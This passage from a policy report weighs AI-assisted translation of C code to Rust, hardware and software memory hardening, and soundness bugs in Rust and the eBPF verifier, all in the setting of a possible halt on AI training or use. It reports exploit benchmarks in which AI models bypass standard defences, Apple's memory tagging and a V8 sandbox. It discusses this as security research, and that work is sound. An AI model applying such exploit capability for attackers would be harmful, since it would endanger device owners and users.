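Two larger efforts aim at old C code in general. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs TRACTOR, which Wallach manages. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the target as Rust that matches a skilled developer's quality and style, so a port full of leftover raw pointers would not meet it. Six teams started in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates them. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports a $5 million award to a team from four universities. Six awards of that size would total $30 million.

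Progress has been quick. In spring 2025, the best model solved 15 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark of 100 C projects, or 37 per cent if it could repair its errors (Larson 2025, *Translating C to Rust*). By August 2026, Intel's tool had produced translations that passed every test for 75 of TRACTOR's 80 second-round test projects. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the strongest model available. The two benchmarks differ, and none of the 80 projects has more than 3,000 lines, so the figures don't give a rate of improvement.

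Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that the old and new code are equivalent than to translate the code, and a team will want that evidence before it abandons its C code. Many old libraries have poor tests. Intel therefore had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries. The tests covered a median of 91 per cent of branches, at a median cost of $4.20 per library, and guided the translator as effectively as expert-written tests did. Tests can still miss differences, and Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes work on a stricter check, a proof that the C and Rust versions behave the same.

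The second effort is still a proposal. In *The Great Refactor*, published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Bradley and Sastry call for a new non-profit to move 100 million lines of open-source code to Rust before 2030. The project would cost $100 million, of which the government would pay $50 million to $75 million. daily.dev, summarising an article in IEEE Spectrum, lists the money as still to be secured. The non-profit would choose widely used libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation, and it would help users switch. The daily.dev summary also says that AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines, but Bun has made that figure obsolete.

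The budget looks generous compared with what recent projects have spent. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) discusses two AI rewrites of curl, the data-transfer library Stenberg maintains. The developer of one claims to have spent $8,600.

| Project | Lines of old code | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate cited by Wallach | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 |
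| The Great Refactor (planned) | 100 million | $100 million | $1.00 |
| Bun | 535,496 | $165,000 | $0.31 |
| One rewrite of curl | 185,000 | $8,600 | $0.05 |
| libgit2 example, before repairs | 112,000 | about $2,500 | $0.02 |

The three finished projects paid these sums for AI models alone. At Bun's price, translating 100 million lines would cost about $31 million, which leaves more than two-thirds of the budget for people, and the work will probably need all of it. Gergely Orosz argues in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port like Bun's takes money for the model, an extremely robust test suite, and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. A library maintained by one tired volunteer may have neither the tests nor the engineer.

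### New logic errors

A rewrite can introduce flaws that the old program didn't have. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has replaced its basic file commands with Rust versions. *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that an audit found 113 issues in them and that Ubuntu's maker published 44 CVEs. None was a memory error. Most were logic errors introduced during the rewrite, and one let the delete command bypass the guard against erasing the whole system. Translation can also preserve old flaws. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that some classes of vulnerability in C programs remain in the Rust that models produce.

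Kelley asks why anyone should trust Bun's test suite to catch errors in a million lines of new Rust when it missed so many in the Zig code. Part of the answer is that many of the missed bugs were uses after free or forgotten clean-up, and Rust's compiler catches or prevents most of those without a test. The compiler helps much less with logic errors, and 19 regressions got past the tests. Matsakis (2026), a programming language designer who thinks Rust suits AI agents very well, accepts in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* that neither tests nor types can show that a program is correct.

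Someone translating a program has an advantage over someone writing a new one, because the old version can supply the expected output for any input. Differential fuzzing uses this well as long as the new code is meant to behave like the old. Once developers start improving the design, they have to judge more of the differences themselves. Sumner's approach of porting closely first and cleaning up gradually afterwards therefore seems safer than redesigning a program while translating it, though it leaves more unsafe code in the meantime.

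### The value of rewriting mature code

Many of the flaws in old code have already been fixed, so rewriting it removes fewer per line, which is why Google left most of Android's C and C++ alone. Stenberg counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl between January and mid-November 2026 and thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17 per cent. The proportion may be much higher elsewhere. Botmonster Tech quotes the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who thinks Rust would have caught about 80 per cent of the kernel's past CVEs.

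Bradley and Sastry expect their project to save $2 billion, and their assumptions allow a rough check. They suppose that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Preventing one is then worth

0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000.

Savings of $2 billion correspond to about 74,000 memory errors, or 740 per million lines. That is not far below the historical rate of 1,000 that Google gives for Android's C and C++ code, and it is probably too high for mature libraries. But the project would cover its $100 million cost at 37 memory errors per million lines, a twentieth of the 740. Rewriting the riskiest libraries could therefore pay for itself even if most of the flaws are already gone, provided that people use the new versions.

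### Who maintains the new version

Stenberg mainly argues that writing the code once was never the hard part. While agents spent about three weeks translating curl, its developers merged more than 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes and a few vulnerability fixes. Neither rewrite has those fixes. Users also rely on curl's decades-long record of not breaking their programs, which a new project can't have. He doesn't believe in rewrites into any language.

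He concedes that the rewriters could translate curl's changes as they arrive, about 11 a day. AI makes that practical, but somebody still has to check the results and take responsibility for them. A company like Google can replace a C library in its own products without waiting for the maintainers to agree, although it may then have to maintain the replacement itself. For everyone else, a rewrite without the maintainers' support is likely to fall behind the original, even if it starts out good. The Great Refactor rightly treats adoption as part of the job, and its organisers should probably ask the maintainers before translating anything.

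A rewritten project can come to depend on AI for maintenance even when it has the original author's support. Piirainen reports that in the month before Bun's release, an automated account made 15,800 changes to the project and Sumner made 790, while more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting. Bun's team still understands the overall design because the Rust code follows the Zig code, but it increasingly depends on Claude to maintain the program.

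### Rewriting during a halt

All these projects used existing models, so the work could continue during a training-only halt. Today's models are good enough to rewrite many programs that have good tests. Money and engineers would be harder to find than suitable models.

A halt on using AI models could stop much of this rewriting. Bun has already experienced a small disruption of this kind, when US export controls made Fable temporarily unavailable, as Orosz reports. Intel got its results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so a restriction on only the strongest models would still allow smaller translations. Ports on Bun's scale might have to wait, because Sumner describes his method as the limit of what a Mythos-class model can do.

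Finished translations would keep their value in either case, because Rust's compiler doesn't need AI. A government that expects a halt on use therefore has a reason to pay for rewrites of critical libraries now. It should require that people can maintain the new code without AI, because a halt on use would also remove the AI agents that projects like Bun rely on for daily repairs.

How a team translates also affects how much usable code it would have if a ban interrupted the work. Bun's agents converted everything before any of it worked, so a ban halfway through would have left Sumner with the old Zig program and a lot of unusable Rust. Intel's tool produces a working mixture of C and Rust after each successful step, so a team that lost access to the model after translating 60 per cent of a library could still ship the library with that part in Rust.

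## Protecting C and C++ code that is not rewritten

A lot of old C and C++ will stay in use even if AI translation keeps improving, because the code lacks good tests or nobody will pay to translate it. Hardening protects this code without rewriting it. A hardened program stops when a flaw causes a bad memory access, so an attacker who could have taken over the machine can only crash the program. This makes each flaw in the stock less useful to attackers, including flaws nobody has found yet, but it doesn't reduce the stock or the inflow of new flaws.

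None of these measures needs an AI model, so they would work equally well under a halt on training or on use.

### Bounds checks in the C++ standard library

C++ comes with a standard library of ready-made data structures, such as `std::vector`, a list that keeps track of its own length. Traditionally, the library doesn't check that length when a program asks for an element:

```cpp
std::vector<int> v = {1, 2, 3};
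int x = v[3];          // the last element is v[2]
```

When a program asks for an item past the end of a list, an ordinary library reads whatever comes next in memory. A hardened library compares the requested position with the list's length and stops the program, as Rust would. Developers get the check by changing a setting and recompiling, without editing their code.

Google turned on hardening checks in Chrome in 2022 and later made them the default on its servers. *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that the checks slowed Google's services by 0.30 per cent on average. Engineers first enabled the checks in tests, which exposed hundreds of bugs, and then in live services over several months. The rollout took more than a year, so another company could complete one during a halt of a year or two.

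The checks exposed over 1,000 bugs, a few of them more than a decade old. Fixing them cut crashes from invalid memory accesses by 30 per cent. Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. By comparison, open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws found by Claude models by November 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because many of Google's bugs were probably harmless, but a compiler setting clearly replaced some bug hunting.

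The checks probably also guard against many out-of-bounds errors that they haven't exposed but that an attacker could trigger. They exposed a thousand bugs in hundreds of millions of lines, which is at most about ten per million lines, whereas Google's historical figure for Android's C and C++ is 1,000 vulnerabilities per million. Google's server code may be better than Android's, but tests and ordinary traffic also trigger only a small part of a program's flaws.

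Hardening the library does little about use-after-free errors, such as when a program keeps a pointer into a list that has since moved in memory. This gap is serious because, according to Google, out-of-bounds errors made up only 40 per cent of the memory-safety flaws that attackers were known to have exploited between 2014 and 2023, though it could not classify 11 per cent of the cases.

The hardened library doesn't protect C code such as FFmpeg and wolfSSL, because C programs don't use these data structures. It also doesn't protect C++ code that uses raw pointers. Google is moving its own raw-pointer code to a checked alternative called Safe Buffers, which requires changes to the source code.

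The standard library is a sensible place to start hardening C++ code. Dionne, Rebert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale* that other C++ code builds on the library's basic types, so one change there reaches a huge number of programs. Google (2025) estimates that it has about a billion lines of C++ and considers fuzzing and similar tools insufficient for that much code. The 2026 version of the C++ standard includes a hardened library, and Sutter, a C++ specialist, notes that Apple already uses this kind of hardening across its platforms.

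### Safer allocators

C programs can get some protection from the allocator, the code behind `malloc` that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. A phone maker can replace the allocator for the whole system in a software update.

Android's allocator, Scudo, surrounds each large block with guard pages, memory that the program may not touch. When an overflow runs off the end of the block, it hits a guard page, and the processor stops the program every time. This is how Scudo contained the one near miss in Android's Rust code. However, a bad index can still point past the guard page into another block.

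Small blocks can't have guard pages of their own because the processor sets access rights for whole pages, which are 16 kilobytes on an iPhone. Giving a 32-byte block its own page would use 512 times as much memory.

Apple's allocators also protect small blocks by grouping together those that hold the same type of data. After a program frees a block that held a network connection, for example, the allocator avoids reusing that space for text an attacker could write. An attacker can still misuse the freed memory, but has much less control over what is in it. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, these allocators are at least as fast as the ones they replaced. Apple introduced them for the kernel in iOS 15 and for other software in iOS 17, so many older iPhones have them too.

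Android phones vary more because some don't use Scudo, even though it is the default. Vander Stoep says Google is still trying to make it mandatory for phone makers. Until then, Google will issue CVE numbers for sufficiently serious flaws that Scudo could have blocked.

### Memory tagging

Memory tagging can catch both buffer overflows and use-after-free errors, even in small blocks of memory. When a program allocates memory, the allocator attaches a small number, called a tag, to both the block and the pointer. The processor compares the two tags on every access and stops the program if they differ.

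Suppose `msg` points to a 32-byte block with tag 5. The program frees the block, and the allocator changes the memory's tag to 11 before reusing it. The old pointer still has tag 5, so a later read through it fails. An overflow also fails if it reaches a neighbouring block with a different tag.

Arm's widely used design has four-bit tags, which allow 16 values. If the attacker reaches a block whose tag is random and unknown to them, the chance that the access passes is

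1/16 = 6.25 per cent.

An exploit that needs two independent lucky matches works on average once in 256 attempts. If it needs only one and the attacker can keep trying, the chance of at least one match in *n* attempts is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ, which passes 50 per cent at the eleventh attempt. A server that restarts automatically after every crash may allow that many attempts. An attack that needs one match and tries each of a million phones once would get into about 62,500 and crash about 937,500, which the phone maker would probably notice.

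Defenders have better odds when the allocator always gives neighbouring blocks different tags, because an overflow into the next block then always fails the tag check. Their odds are much worse if the attacker can learn the tag. Apple cites research showing that this was possible on Google's Pixel phones.

Arm published its design in 2019, mainly as a tool for finding bugs. Apple judged the original too weak to stop real attackers, partly because it did not check access to untagged memory such as global variables. Arm released an improved version in 2022, and Apple built it into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in 2025 as Memory Integrity Enforcement, which is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Google offers tagging on Android as an option for people at high risk of attack.

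Apple's attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. It took real exploit chains (series of flaws that together give an attacker control of a phone) and tried to rebuild them on the new system, using new bugs to replace any steps that no longer worked. Apple charts six of these chains and reports that the team could not restore any. This is good evidence because a spyware company would also look for replacement bugs, although the team was testing its own employer's product.

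Tag checks miss a few errors. If a record contains a 16-byte name followed by a field that records whether the user is an administrator, both are in one block and share one tag, so an overflow from the name into the next field passes the check. Apple considers such flaws extremely rare and seldom sufficient for a complete attack.

Arm's design stores a four-bit tag for every 16 bytes, which takes up about 3 per cent of the tagged memory. Apple also gave up chip area and processor speed to support memory tagging. It calls the effect on performance minimal but gives no figure.

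Tagging can also help defenders find flaws. Each mismatch stops the program at the moment of the error and leaves a record, so developers can learn of an unknown flaw from an ordinary crash or a failed attack. During a halt, millions of phones that use tagging would keep producing these records.

### CHERI

CHERI is a processor design whose memory protection doesn't depend on luck. A CHERI pointer holds an address together with the limits of the memory it may reach. In the C function `read_name` from the start of this report, the pointer to `name` would cover bytes 0 to 15, and the processor would block a write to byte 16 however often the attacker tried. This works because a program can't forge a pointer or extend a pointer's limits. CHERIoT, which began at Microsoft as a version of CHERI for small devices, makes both guarantees and adds protection against use after free that also works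 every time.

CHERI can even stop the overflow from the name into the administrator field, if the compiler restricts the pointer to the name field. Most C code needs recompiling but little editing, although code that treats pointers as ordinary numbers may need more.

The extra information doubles the size of a pointer, to 128 bits on a 64-bit machine (Kurd, 2025, *CHERI-RISC-V Standardisation*). The processor also gets bigger. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) reports that CHERIoT makes a very small core 57 per cent larger, while ordinary memory protection makes it 42 per cent larger. A manufacturer that would have included ordinary protection anyway therefore needs only about 11 per cent more area to use CHERIoT instead. Orensanz Martinez runs lowRISC, which develops the core, so an independent figure would be useful.

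The main obstacle is that hardly any CHERI chips exist. CHERI Alliance's *ICENI* describes more than a decade of research, much of it on simulators and reprogrammable chips. RISC-V International's *Codasip Announces First Commercial Implementation of CHERI Memory Protection* (2023) announced a commercial processor design, but the first CHERIoT chips arrived from the factory only around March 2026, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). CHERIoT (2025) reported that the manufacturer planned to scale up to mass production in 2026. The University of Cambridge is still helping to standardise CHERI for RISC-V, an open family of processor designs, and is also working on European definitions of memory safety that buyers could put into contracts.

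### Replacing the hardware

Software hardening can reach a phone in its next update, but memory tagging and CHERI need new chips. Apple's memory-tagging system requires an A19, M5 or later processor, according to its support pages. If people keep an iPhone for four years on average, at most about 30 per cent of the iPhones in use could have had the system by December 2026.

The table shows how quickly a new chip would spread if every new device had it from the first day of a halt and owners replaced the same number of devices each year. The device lifetimes are illustrative.

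| Years in service | Protected after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (such as a phone) | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 10 (such as a hospital scanner) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 20 (such as a factory controller) | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Even these figures are optimistic for industrial equipment, because manufacturers must first design products around the new chip and get them approved. A CHERI programme that began on the first day of a three-year halt would probably protect almost no factory controllers by the end.

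Software hardening is also difficult on such equipment. Much of its code is written in C, so a hardened C++ library doesn't help, and many small processors lack the memory management that guard pages rely on. Vander Stoep calls firmware (the software built into a device) high-risk and hard to secure, because it has broad privileges and tight performance limits, and few of the usual protections work on it.

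A crash may also do more damage there. A web server can restart in seconds with few people noticing, but an attacker who can repeatedly crash a water pump's controller can keep the pump from working. A strict check may also stop the controller over an error that would have done no harm. CHERIoT divides software into compartments, which could help a device confine a failure to one part, but only new devices will have it.

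Owners of machines already installed have two practical options: take them off the network or put a memory-safe wrapper in front of them. AI bug hunting doesn't offer much more where the manufacturer no longer issues patches. A halt therefore harms the owners of such machines less than you would expect from the number of flaws in them.

### Whether AI-built exploits get through

AI models have become much better at getting past common defences. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an attack that ran the agent's own code. The researchers then repeated the successful cases with standard defences switched on.

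| Model | Exploits with defences off | Exploits with defences on | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |

The defences stopped most exploits from every model, but a smaller share of those from the stronger models. If that pattern continues, existing hardening will become less effective with each new generation of models. A training halt would slow this decline.

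The test may understate what attackers can do. Each agent had one attempt at each flaw, and in a longer run, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. The results were also worse for V8, where 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 exploits survived. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report a separate test on 41 V8 flaws in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. The model ran its own code in 21 cases, despite a sandbox meant to contain such flaws. In May they expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months.

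*ExploitGym* covered defences such as loading programs at random addresses. Wang and colleagues did not test hardened C++ libraries, memory tagging or CHERI, so the 29 per cent figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

The best evidence on tagging comes from Calif, a security company whose researchers got past Apple's tagging system on a Mac with an M5 chip. They found the flaws on 25 April 2026 with help from Mythos Preview, and by 1 May they had a working exploit that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the Mac. Calif says Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known bug classes, but that getting past the new protection without human experts would be "tricky". The researchers reported in July that Apple had fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6 (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026).

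The attack is consistent with Apple's tests, since Apple never claimed perfect security and the attack used new flaws. It also started from an account on the machine, whereas spyware usually has to get in from outside. But a small team took about a week to defeat a protection that Apple had spent five years building. A halt only on training would let such teams keep using the same model.

In a second case, it isn't clear whether the researchers had to get past memory tagging. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the announcement of a talk by the researcher Stefan Esser about exclaves, isolated parts of Apple's operating system that protect functions such as the camera light. According to the announcement, an AI agent kept finding bugs until Esser's team could run its own code on the newest Apple devices. The announcement doesn't mention memory tagging.

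## Errors in Rust and in the programs that check safety

Code ported from C to Rust needs much less hardening, but some memory errors remain. Kobzol (2026) explains in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that the vast majority of memory errors in Rust require the keyword `unsafe`. The rest come mainly from mistakes in the Rust compiler. In the second half of 2026, researchers using AI models reported both kinds of error in code that nearly every Rust program depends on.

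### What unsafe code is for

The keyword `unsafe` permits a handful of extra operations, above all following a raw pointer and calling functions that the compiler can't vouch for.

Some programs can't do without them. Suppose a small computer sends a letter through its serial port whenever a program writes to a certain address:

```rust
let port = 0x1000_0000 as *mut u8;
unsafe { port.write_volatile(b'A'); }
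```

The address comes from the chip's manual. The compiler can't check the write because it can't tell whether the address holds a serial port, the program's own data, or nothing at all. Every operating-system kernel and device driver needs some lines like these.

Calls into C need unsafe code for a similar reason. The Rust compiler has only a declaration of the C function, which might list an address and a length as its inputs, but not the function's code.

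Programmers also use unsafe code for speed, usually in small pieces inside ordinary functions. This one contains a mistake:

```rust
pub fn first_byte(data: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *data.get_unchecked(0) }
}
```

`get_unchecked` skips the bounds check. When the list is empty, `first_byte` reads a byte outside it. It looks like any other safe function to callers, so a program with no unsafe code of its own can call it and read memory it shouldn't. Rust programmers call such a function unsound. Bae, Kim and colleagues point out in *RUDRA* that a single bug in unsafe code, including code in the libraries a program uses, breaks the safety guarantee of the whole program.

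Rust programmers also blame libraries more readily than C programmers do. C's standard function for measuring the length of a text string usually crashes if a program gives it the address zero, and C programmers blame the program. A safe Rust function that behaved like this would count as faulty, even if no existing program called it that way. Kobzol therefore objects when people compare CVE counts for the two languages and conclude that Rust isn't memory-safe.

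### FORGE's findings in the standard library

Rust's standard library supplies the lists, text functions and file operations that most programs use, and much of it relies on unsafe code inside safe functions. In November 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory-safety flaws in the library, which it had found with Hyenas, a research version of Microsoft's AI vulnerability scanner MDASH. Some let a program written entirely in safe Rust cause undefined behaviour, meaning the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does.

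*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces the flaws to three kinds of misplaced trust. Older or simplified cases can show how each works without using FORGE's own.

Some unsafe code relies on other code not to panic. A Rust program panics when one of Rust's checks fails, as the bounds check in `read_name` did at byte 16. The program abandons what it was doing and cleans up its data, and it may then continue elsewhere. `String::retain` deletes characters from a text, and the caller supplies a function that decides which ones to keep. The kept characters move forward to fill the gaps. Before Rust 1.49, if the caller's function panicked halfway through, the text could contain a fragment of a character. Other text functions skip some checks because Rust texts are always supposed to be valid, so they could then access the wrong memory.

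Other unsafe code assumes that users' implementations are correct. The library function `read_to_end` collects data from any source, including sources that programmers define, and each source reports how many bytes it has delivered. Before Rust 1.50, the function didn't check that number. If a source written entirely in safe code put 10 bytes into a 32-byte buffer but mistakenly reported 1,000, the library could treat 968 bytes beyond the buffer as part of the data.

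The remaining flaws come from trusting the underlying system. On Linux, a program can request the network address of the computer it is connected to. The program supplies a buffer, and the kernel writes the address into it and reports the address's length. If the buffer is too small, the kernel cuts the address short but still reports the full length. Unsafe code that takes this length as the number of bytes in the buffer will read past the end.

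To catch that last mistake, a reviewer has to know both the Rust code and the detailed rules of each operating system it runs on. Bae writes that bugs at this boundary can now be found, while programmers still have difficulty avoiding the two more familiar patterns. AI models probably help most with the boundary bugs, because they can compare code with documentation that few people have read closely. RUDRA, an analysis tool from 2021, searched Rust packages for the two familiar patterns without using a language model, so that part of the search could continue even if a halt covered the use of AI models.

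### The virtual machine monitor

Unsafe code is most dangerous where it handles requests from strangers. A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer, and a program called a virtual machine monitor keeps them apart. The monitor passes data between the virtual machines and real hardware, so it has to use raw memory addresses.

Claude Mythos Preview found a memory-corruption flaw in a production monitor written in a memory-safe language. According to Carlini and colleagues, the flaw was in one of the unsafe operations. A malicious customer could write outside the intended memory in the monitor's process on the host. An attacker could easily crash the host this way, but the model did not manage to build a working exploit to take it over. The team withheld the product's name in April because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw.

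This case is more worrying than Android's one near miss, which Google caught before release. Anyone with a credit card can rent a virtual machine, and cloud companies choose memory-safe monitors because they expect some customers to be hostile. But, as with Bun, a reviewer looking for the flaw could at least have started with the unsafe blocks.

### Four ways to look for logic bugs

AddressSanitizer can't confirm a logic bug, because the program usually runs normally and just gives a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, defines such bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules, or invariants, that govern how a program should work. The study tested four ways of using a language model to find them:

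1. In agentic code review, the model reads and tests the code much as Claude Mythos Preview did in its search for zero-days.
2. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code always obeys a rule. A step that it can't justify points to a possible bug.
3. In model-assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks for the rule, and a fuzzer generates inputs that might break them.
4. In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program with unknowns in place of actual values and works out which inputs would lead to which result. The model directs the tool.

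*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test, which used 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the Rust PNG library image-png, and four in two compression libraries. Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before each fix and had three runs at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. A run succeeded if any of its inputs produced different results in the fixed and unfixed versions.

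In the blind trials the model had only the code. In the informed trials the researchers also told it which rule the code broke.

| Method | Bugs found blind, out of 21 | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading, because Pogorelec reports that the model found them by reading the source code and that the symbolic tool confirmed only two. So the methods that worked were the two in which the model mostly reads and reasons.

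More capable models also found many more of the 21 bugs in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. If a halt had frozen training at Opus 4.5, defenders would have a third of the current success rate on this test. The true gap is probably smaller, because the set of bugs is small and newer models have memorized some of them, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*.

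The informed trials suggest a partial substitute for better models. Telling Mythos 5 the rule raised its score with informal proofs from eight to 21, a larger gain than upgrading from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 produced in blind code review. During a training-only halt, maintainers could write down the rules their programs should follow and give them to an existing model. The trial conditions favored this approach, though, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the code broke. A maintainer might have to write down hundreds of rules without knowing which one matters.

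The runs also turned up 316 other bugs in the old versions. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. The team then looked at current software and found a macOS flaw that gave any local user full control of the machine. Memory protection does not prevent logic flaws like that one. The team also found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips, that let someone swap firmware after it was checked but before it was loaded. The results most relevant to Rust's guarantee came from two other programs that check safety, the Rust compiler and the eBPF verifier in Linux.

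### Safe Rust that reads freed memory

A safety checker analyzes a program before it runs and approves or rejects it. When it rejects a harmless program, the programmer has to rewrite a few lines. Approving a harmful program is a more serious error, called a soundness bug, because users lose the protection without anyone noticing.

Anthropic asked Claude to prove that the Rust compiler never accepts safe code that breaks the rules, and Claude found several dozen counterexamples. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, explains a five-line example. The program stores a number in a table and borrows one entry to change it. While it is still working out which column to use, it discards the row, which frees the memory that holds the number. The compiler does not detect the conflict, so the program keeps a reference to the freed memory. Miri, a tool that runs Rust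 programs slowly and checks their memory accesses, reports a use after free.

The bug dates from April 2019, when the Rust developers switched on new rules for how long a borrow lasts. It was reported on 4 August 2026 and was still open on 3 December, although a contributor was working on a fix. According to Faisal, about 178 similar soundness issues are also open.

An even older hole became public in October. Rust lets a programmer declare that a container may hold only data that stays valid for the program's whole run. Owen (2026) shows in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* how a program can put a short-lived reference into such a container anyway. Clean-up code that relies on the declaration can then save the reference somewhere that outlives the data.

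Neither hole puts ordinary Rust programs in much danger. Anthropic describes its findings as bugs, not security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. The Rust project says that exploiting the 11-year-old hole takes clean-up code written with malicious intent, and that a bug nobody found for so long can't be easy to hit by accident. This argument is reasonable but slightly too strong, because a program that did hit the hole by accident might crash once a month, and its developers might never trace the cause.

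A malicious contributor could use such a hole to slip a memory error into code that looks safe, and reviewers who search only for the word `unsafe` would miss it. But somebody who can add code to a program rarely needs a hole to do harm. Safe Rust can delete files or send passwords to a stranger, and on Linux it can open the program's own memory as a file and overwrite it. The holes matter most to services that compile and run other people's Rust and rely on the absence of unsafe code to keep those programs contained.

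### The eBPF verifier

Linux lets users load small programs into the running kernel through a system called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. Code in the kernel can potentially read and change anything on the machine, so a part of the kernel called the verifier first examines each eBPF program and rejects any that it can't show to be safe. An approved program then runs with few further checks, which keeps it fast.

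Using informal proofs, Claude found more than 100 soundness bugs in the verifier. One of them, CVE-2026-98041, had been there since 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges. It involved a rule that certain pointers are never null, or in other words never equal to zero. Antipov explains that the verifier wrongly applied this rule to comparisons of 32 bits. A full address has 64 bits, and an address that isn't zero can still end in 32 zeros:

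0x00000001 00000000

If a program compares only the last 32 bits with zero, they are equal, but the verifier assumes they cannot be. It can therefore approve a program because it assumes one branch will never run, and the processor then runs that branch. Kernel developers have corrected this flaw and have been releasing fixes for the others in recent months.

The verifier is written in C, but an exact translation into Rust would have kept the mistake, because the verifier used its own memory correctly while approving a program that misused the kernel's memory. The Rust compiler can make the same kind of mistake, even though most of it is already written in Rust.

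A soundness bug is much more dangerous in the verifier than in the compiler because of who writes the programs each one checks. The compiler normally checks code from developers who want it to work, and most of them will never stumble on a soundness bug. The verifier may have to check a program from an attacker who has studied its bugs and is trying to get past it.

### How many of these flaws attackers could reach

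For most of these flaws, an attacker would already need some kind of foothold.

| Flaw | What an attacker needs first | Worst result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Standard library flaws found by FORGE | A program that uses the faulty function in an unlucky way | Undefined behaviour in safe Rust |
| Seven-year-old compiler flaw | A chance to write code that the victim compiles | A read of freed memory |
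| CVE-2026-98041 in the eBPF verifier | An account on the machine and permission to load eBPF programs | Higher privileges |
| Virtual machine monitor flaw | A virtual machine on the same host | A crash of the host |

Many versions of Linux now block eBPF programs from ordinary users by default, so many attackers who have an account cannot reach the verifier. None of the flaws in the table has led to a reported attack in which a stranger takes over a phone or server by sending it a file. Android's C++ video decoder had a flaw in November 2026 that could allow such an attack.

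The danger is therefore smaller than the number of flaws suggests. Of the more than 100 bugs in the verifier, the published accounts describe only one as giving an attacker higher privileges. Others may do so too, since finding a soundness bug doesn't show whether it is exploitable. The flaw in the virtual machine monitor may also be worse than it looked in April. Mythos Preview failed to turn it into a takeover, but newer models might succeed.

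### Whether Rust code still needs AI bug hunting

Some people will take these results as proof that defenders need AI bug hunting even after a move to Rust. The best evidence for this view is how old the flaws are. Skilled programmers have worked on Rust's compiler and standard library for more than a decade, with good tools and a strong interest in this sort of error, but they missed bugs that AI models then found. A halt in 2025 would have left many of those bugs unfound for longer.

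But finding a bug in Rust's foundations often does little to protect users from attack. Most of these bugs affect only programs that do something unusual, whereas a typical memory error in a C image decoder exposes everyone who opens a malicious picture. If defenders had to give up one of the two searches during a halt, they should keep looking in the C code.

The more hopeful interpretation is that Rust concentrates memory errors in a small base of shared code, where one repair helps everyone who uses it. Android's figures support this, since only about 4 per cent of its Rust is unsafe. Reviewers also have to read some of the safe code nearby, because an unsafe line may rely on a length that a safe line has calculated. But even if they read four safe lines for every unsafe one, they would read only 20 per cent of the program, whereas in C they would have to read all of it.

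Conventional tools can check a small base too. Zech (2026) describes Kani, a model checker that examines every possible input within set limits instead of trying samples. The campaign to verify Rust's standard library runs more than 16,000 Kani checks on every change to the code. In other industrial Rust projects, Kani found six previously unknown bugs. It doesn't need an AI model to run, so it would keep working under either variant of a halt, although under a strict halt on use, people would have to write new checks without AI help.

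The hopeful interpretation needs two corrections. First, much unsafe code isn't shared between projects. The virtual machine monitor's flaw was in the product's own code, and Bun had more than 13,000 unsafe blocks in May. Each project that accesses hardware or calls C libraries has its own unsafe blocks to check.

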